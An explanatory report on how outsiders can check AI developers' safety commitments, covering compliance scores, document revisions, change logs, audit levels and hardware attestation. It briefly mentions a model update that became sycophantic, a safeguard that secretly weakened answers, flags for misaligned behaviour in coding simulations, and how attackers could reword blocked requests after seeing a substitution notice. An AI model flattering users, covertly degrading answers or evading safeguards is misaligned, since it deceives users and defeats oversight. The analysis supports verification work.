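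Those zeros may reflect a lack of disclosure, because the researchers gave credit only for what companies had made public. A company with excellent security and no public account of it would score the same as one with no security. Scoring this way puts useful pressure on companies to publish, and the researchers recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments. But the 53 per cent measures only publicly demonstrated compliance, and actual compliance could be higher.

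A score can change a lot depending on which commitments are included and whether late work counts as a success. Suppose a company made 20 commitments. It met 9 on time, met 2 late and failed 3, while 2 are disputed and 4 can't be determined. Counting only the 9 as successes gives 45 per cent. Leaving out the six disputed or undetermined commitments gives 9 out of 14, or 64 per cent, and counting late work as well gives 79 per cent. Publishing all five counts lets readers apply their own rule.

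The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and assessed companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. A fair comparison would use the same companies and indicators in both years.

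The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices. The best grade in both the summer and winter editions of 2025 was a C+. The summer edition found that no major company was adequately addressing the risks of advanced AI. The grades reflect the experts' judgement of a company's practices, so a company that promised little could keep every promise and still get a low grade.

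The Midas Project's Watchtower lists individual changes to companies' safety policies, along with apparent violations. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group complains that companies write the standards that others use to grade them. A list of incidents is better than an average for checking a particular release, because readers can trace each entry to a document and a date. It is less suitable for ranking companies, since a developer that publishes detailed promises gives critics more to find.

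### When companies edit the documents

Scorers usually read the version of a document that is online, which may not be the version that applied to the release. For example, GPT-4.1 came out on 14 April 2025, one day before the date on OpenAI's new framework. The new framework no longer tracked persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people's beliefs or actions, as a risk category. A scorer using the framework now online would not check whether OpenAI had assessed GPT-4.1 for persuasion, although the older version still applied on the day of release.

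Editing a framework can also hide an earlier dispute. If OpenAI added the words "in conjunction with" to its framework, a later reader could mark GPT-5.3-Codex as compliant without noticing that the dispute was entirely about the February wording. The reverse mistake is to say that a model released in March broke a stricter rule that the company adopted in June.

Revised system cards cause similar errors. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 originally described a safeguard that would secretly weaken some answers, but the company replaced that passage two days after the launch. Anyone who scored the card on openness towards users after reading only one version would miss either the original policy or the correction. Anthropic's changelog helps, but many companies replace a file without publishing one.

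Late documents are a further problem for any index with a fixed closing date. A scorer checking on 17 July 2025 would have given xAI no credit for a Grok 4 report, but a scorer checking in September would have found one online. If the later scorer recorded only that the report existed, xAI would look the same as a company that published on launch day.

The solution is to store two verdicts for each commitment, one from release day and one from the latest check, each with the version of the document it is based on. For Grok 4's report, assuming it was due on release day, the verdicts would be "unmet on 9 July 2025" and "late, card dated 20 August 2025". An index can use either verdict, as long as it uses the same one for every company.

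## What developers can disclose and what disclosure costs

Many of the unresolved verdicts on past releases depend on a fact the developer already has, such as which checkpoint it tested or which model a release came from. Some of these facts would take minutes to publish, while others would need an outside auditor or special hardware. The table lists the options roughly from easiest to hardest.

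| Disclosure | What outsiders could then do | Who does it, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Dated change log | Match a change in behaviour to an update | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic |
| Fixed identifier for every served version | Repeat a test on the same weights | Anthropic; OpenAI for dated snapshots |
| Checkpoint named beside each test result | Tell whether a safety result covers the released model | OpenAI, in its August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 |
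| Parent-model field | Draw the family tree and work out which duties apply | Many uploaders on Hugging Face; Cursor since Composer 2.5 |
| Notice when another model answers | Set aside answers from a substitute | Anthropic |
| Research access to retired versions | Check an old result on the model that produced it | Developers of open-weight models |
| Private disclosure to an auditor | Rely on a conclusion drawn from secret records | Developers that give METR or AISI special access |
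| Cryptographic attestation | Confirm which configuration produced an answer | Nobody yet at the scale of a major chatbot, as far as is public |

### Change logs and labels

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a dated change log, which had six entries by the end of September. In the entry for 22 September, OpenAI says it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anyone who cited the earlier scores therefore knows to check them. The entry doesn't give the old scores, so readers need a saved copy of the earlier card to see how large the error was.

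This log tracks changes to a document and has no entry for the image fault that OpenAI fixed in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 25 September, although an appendix to the card covers both models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set a higher standard, defining a change log as a description of each change to the model, clear to a technical reader, with a new version number each time. OpenAI's repeated notices about chat-latest fall short because they don't describe the changes. A useful entry could simply list the time, the old and new identifiers, the part that changed and the expected effect.

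Anthropic's fixed identifiers cover the weights but not the classifiers and routing around them. A developer could cover much of the rest by returning a second identifier, for the serving configuration, with every answer. OpenAI's system_fingerprint had roughly this purpose but changed too often to be useful. This second identifier should change only when the developer edits the system prompt, the safeguards or the default settings. Outputs will still vary from run to run when the identifier stays the same, as FINOS, a finance-industry group, warns about fixed versions in general.

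Naming the checkpoint behind each test takes even less work, just a word or two added to a table. The Astra card reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. By then, both a July and an August model had the name "GPT-5.6 Sol". OpenAI says only that figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. Adding "July" or "August" to the name would show which model the comparison used.

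A parent-model field takes slightly more thought, because the parent is often an unreleased checkpoint. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) checks whether developers disclose the models that a release derives from, including any teacher used for distillation, which the EU's documentation form does not clearly cover. A developer could give each private checkpoint a meaningless label, such as K17, and use it consistently. Entries such as "Trained further from K17" would show whether two releases shared a parent or one was trained from the other, without revealing anything about the training data or methods. OpenAI could have answered that question about the April 2025 GPT-4o update in one line.

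Notices that a different model has answered matter most to people who run automated tests. Anthropic's API marks answers that come from a fallback model, so software can separate them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead let ChatGPT and Codex users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This also keeps the results separate, because the user chooses the substitute.

### Version numbers that show the size of a change

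Software developers often use semantic versioning, in which a number such as 2.4.1 has three parts. The first increases when an update may break other people's programs, the second when it adds compatible features, and the third when it only fixes bugs. If AI developers numbered their models this way, researchers could see from the version number alone whether old safety results need repeating.

Model names don't currently work this way. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 models and found 148 naming patterns. Of the changes to weight files, 40.87 per cent were reflected in neither the version names nor the documentation. Among the pairs of versions they compared, weight files had changed in 67 per cent of major updates and 48 per cent of minor ones. Both figures are probably too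 low, because the researchers detected changes by file size, which usually stays the same when a developer retrains a model. Major and minor updates did not differ significantly in six of nine categories of documented change, including architecture, data and performance.

Ajibode and colleagues set out what a better system would require:

- An agreed meaning of "compatible" for models, which does not yet exist.
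- A tool that works out the version number from changes in settings, architecture, data and performance, so that developers don't have to guess.
- Separate metadata fields for the identifier, base model, size and training method, so that the name doesn't have to carry them all.

The first requirement is the hardest. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on new data should usually count as a minor change, because the base model stays the same. That may suit a programmer, but fine-tuning can sharply reduce how often a model refuses dangerous requests. *The AI Changelog Problem* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, defines a major change by its effects, and counts any change that forces customers to update their code or evaluations. This definition is a better starting point for safety, but it requires the developer to measure the effects first.

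Suppose a developer publishes a fixed set of safety tests and raises the first number in a model's version whenever any score moves by more than five points from the last major version. This comparison keeps small updates from adding up unnoticed. The version number would still depend on which tests the developer chose. Under this rule, the sycophantic GPT-4o update could have counted as minor, because OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.

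### Small changes and urgent fixes

Developers can reasonably object that reporting every change would waste engineers' time and make the important entries harder to find. A large service changes its machines and software constantly, and few outsiders would benefit from a description of each change.

The updates that companies already announce are fewer in number. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* presents a study by the Future Society, a non-profit, of 143 changelogs from five developers between October 2023 and January 2025, or fewer than two per company per month. The group judged that 61.1 per cent of the updates could increase systemic risk. That share includes new features and wider availability, such as the launch of an iPhone app, so it does not mean that most updates made a model more dangerous.

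The Future Society proposes a full risk assessment for updates that add capabilities, features or platforms, and a light assessment or none for minor improvements. It also wants standard documentation for every model change. Software could generate most of this documentation. The smallest useful log would automatically record the time and the part affected for each change to the weights, prompts or safeguards. Staff would write a description only when scores on a fixed set of tests changed. The log could omit routine hardware changes. No rule fully solves the problem of updates that seem minor to the developer but turn out to be significant.

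The need to make urgent fixes quickly is a stronger reason for resisting paperwork. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, a rule requiring notice or a new system card before any fix would have left users with the faulty model for longer. OpenAI also puts its rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation in the system message, partly so it can update them quickly if it finds a problem.

A developer can fix the fault first and report it afterwards. It could change the configuration number immediately and publish a log entry within a day or two. If the fault is a security hole, the entry can name the affected part and leave out the details until the danger has passed.

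A dangerous fault is harder to handle in a version that the developer promised not to change. The developer can leave the fault in place, break its promise by altering the version, or withdraw the version and break customers' software. Disclosure tells customers which option the developer chose, but they still face the consequences.

### Keeping retired versions available

Researchers need old model versions to check whether a surprising result was real. Anyone who saved an open model's files can still run them, but access to a closed model normally ends on its retirement date. Anthropic sets a retirement schedule for each model ID. In November 2025 it also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Preserving the weights makes later access possible, but outside researchers would also need a way to send requests to the models.

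Developers' main objection is cost, most of which comes from running a model rather than storing it. Storing one terabyte of weights at $0.02 per gigabyte per month would cost $240 a year. Keeping the model ready on an eight-chip server at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $210,000 a year. A large model may need several such servers, and a developer may have dozens of old versions.

Occasional access would cost much less. If the developer collected researchers' requests and ran the old model for one day a month, the same server would cost about $6,900 a year. The developer would also need to save the old system prompt, filters and serving software. Maintaining old software on new hardware adds costs that these figures don't include.

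Some old versions are also unsafe to offer widely. The developer could limit access to approved researchers and keep current safeguards around the model, but testing the model's original refusal rate would require switching those safeguards off. A sensible minimum is to keep any version described in a system card, used in a published safety test or involved in a known incident.

### Trade secrets and copying

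A complete lineage record could be valuable to a competitor because it would show how often a company retrains its models, which approaches it abandoned and whether its cheap model came from its expensive one. Computing totals would give clues about its costs and methods. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that much of this information is legitimately confidential. They note that thieves have stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies, and that developers withhold details of chemical and biological threats to avoid helping attackers.

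Greater access can also help people who want to copy a model. Log-probabilities and visible reasoning reveal more about a model than its answers alone, so a company trying to distil it may need fewer requests. Detailed descriptions of safeguards can help users get around them.

Outsiders can learn a lot from partial disclosure. Arbitrary checkpoint labels can show which models descend from which without revealing how they were trained. If a law sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, a developer could state whether it exceeded the threshold without giving the total. It could also publish a hash of the weights on release day. Hashing a terabyte at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but an auditor could later use it to check that a file from the developer is the original.

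Monitoring needs only a little access to log-probabilities. The tracking method that Chauvin and colleagues tested uses ten one-token answers per check, or 240 a day for hourly checks. A developer could limit an approved monitor to that many requests, and the answers would be of almost no use for training a rival model.

Visible notices of substitution are better than the alternatives because hidden substitution can spoil honest research without anyone noticing. The drawback is that an attacker who sees a notice learns immediately that a safeguard has caught the request, and can reword it and try again. Publishing only a monthly total would avoid this, but evaluators couldn't use it to remove affected answers from their results. Sending notices only to approved evaluators would help them but leave out independent researchers.

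If a developer keeps a training method secret, the public cannot judge whether the training was harmless, so someone outside the company has to see the records in confidence.

### What an auditor could see instead

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine developers' private records and publish their conclusions in a shortened report. The records they list include model families with their checkpoint histories, training procedures, system prompts, routing rules, computing logs and versions with few safeguards. Auditors might work on company premises, use monitored company devices or examine files in a "clean room", an isolated space that companies already use when negotiating mergers.

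The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What it could establish about lineage | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | How several checkpoints behave; the auditor mostly trusts the company's account of them | Already possible in January 2026 |
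| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Whether the audited model is the one customers get | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Whether the company carried out major undisclosed training | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Whether the company is actively deceiving the auditor, even with small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

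The second level would give outsiders who rely on pre-release tests the most important information they lack. For the invented Heron 3 update, the auditor could write, "The November snapshot descends from the August snapshot, and total training exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations." That statement would settle whether the update made Heron 3 a frontier model in California without revealing the exact computing total or the training method.

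Readers would then have to trust the auditor. Companies often choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason not to upset them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that payment not depend on the findings, and that the industry move towards other ways of paying auditors. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. A public report could at least list what the auditor asked for and did not get.

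An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the model version, safeguards and form of deployment it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed what counts as material for frontier AI. Developers and regulators face the same difficulty with "substantially modified" models, although in an audit the auditor could help decide whether a change is material.

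### How attestation works

Attestation lets a user check which configuration produced an answer without seeing the weights or trusting an auditor's memory of them. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a design based on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that shields running software and data from the machine's operator.

1. The developer commits to a configuration by publishing hashes of the weights, system prompt, safeguards and serving software.
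2. The protected hardware starts the serving software and records a hash of it. The software then hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The hardware creates a signing key and keeps the private half inside. It also produces a report, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's maker, which ties the new signing key to the recorded hashes.
4. The protected software signs each answer together with the request and the configuration.
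5. The user checks the chip maker's signature, compares the recorded hashes with the published ones, and checks that the signature matches the request and answer. If anything differs, the check fails.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) writes the two main signatures as follows, with the symbols slightly simplified:

σ<sub>model</sub> = Sign(Hash(*weights*), *nonce*)

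σ<sub>answer</sub> = Sign(Hash(*prompt*, σ<sub>input</sub>, σ<sub>model</sub>, *output*), *nonce*).

Here *prompt* is the system prompt, σ<sub>input</sub> is a signature on the user's input, and the nonce is a number used only once, which stops a provider from presenting an old signature as new. Because σ<sub>model</sub> is part of the second signature, the check fails if anyone attaches the answer to another model.

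The same method can connect a safety test to a deployed model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an auditing program that runs a benchmark on the secret weights inside protected hardware and certifies the score for the hash of those weights. A customer who later gets an answer signed with the same hash knows that the tested weights produced it. The design relies on open-source serving software so that anyone can check that the software reports the correct hash. A developer that keeps its serving software secret would need an auditor to inspect it.

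### What attestation leaves unproved

A valid signature identifies a configuration but doesn't show whether it is safe. It also doesn't show lineage, because even a small update has a hash that looks unrelated to its parent's. The developer would still have to publish the parent's label or let an auditor certify it.

The signature covers only the parts that the hardware measures. If a safety classifier runs on another machine, the developer can change it without affecting the signature. A single hash for the whole service would change with every software update, but separate hashes for the weights, prompt, safeguards and software would let a researcher see which part had changed.

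Ristea and Mavroudis add that the scheme assumes an honest initial setup and fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. Flaws in the chip could also undermine the scheme. The fourth assurance level in Brundage and colleagues' proposal therefore includes destroying some of the hardware to look for tampering.

The cost at scale is uncertain. *Attestable Audit* lists three generations of Nvidia chips that support protected computing, so part of the hardware already exists. Ristea and Mavroudis say that a commercial service would also need significant engineering and a key-management system, which AI companies do not yet have. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried secure enclaves for confidential evaluations, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

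Signing every answer separately in hardware would be slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reduces the work by hashing the weights once at start-up and combining many records into a tree of hashes, so that the hardware signs only the top. Each user needs only the hashes that connect their answer to the top. For about a million answers, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

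### Zero-knowledge proofs and random checks

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the chip. The provider would prove mathematically that a model with a particular hash produced the answer, without revealing the weights. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) says that existing cryptographic methods are too slow for large language models. Its lighter scheme added 0.97 per cent to the provider's computing time and 0.12 per cent to the user's on Llama 2, which is far smaller than current frontier models.

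Another way to save work is to check only a random sample of answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model, records the scores behind each token, and must prove selected answers on demand. If a provider used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of requests, and checks reliably exposed the answers it produced, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider.

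The records take up about a kilobyte per token, which the researchers consider negligible. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day would generate a petabyte of records daily, so the provider would have to delete them soon. An auditor would need to choose its sample before then, and a researcher who became suspicious months later would find the records gone.
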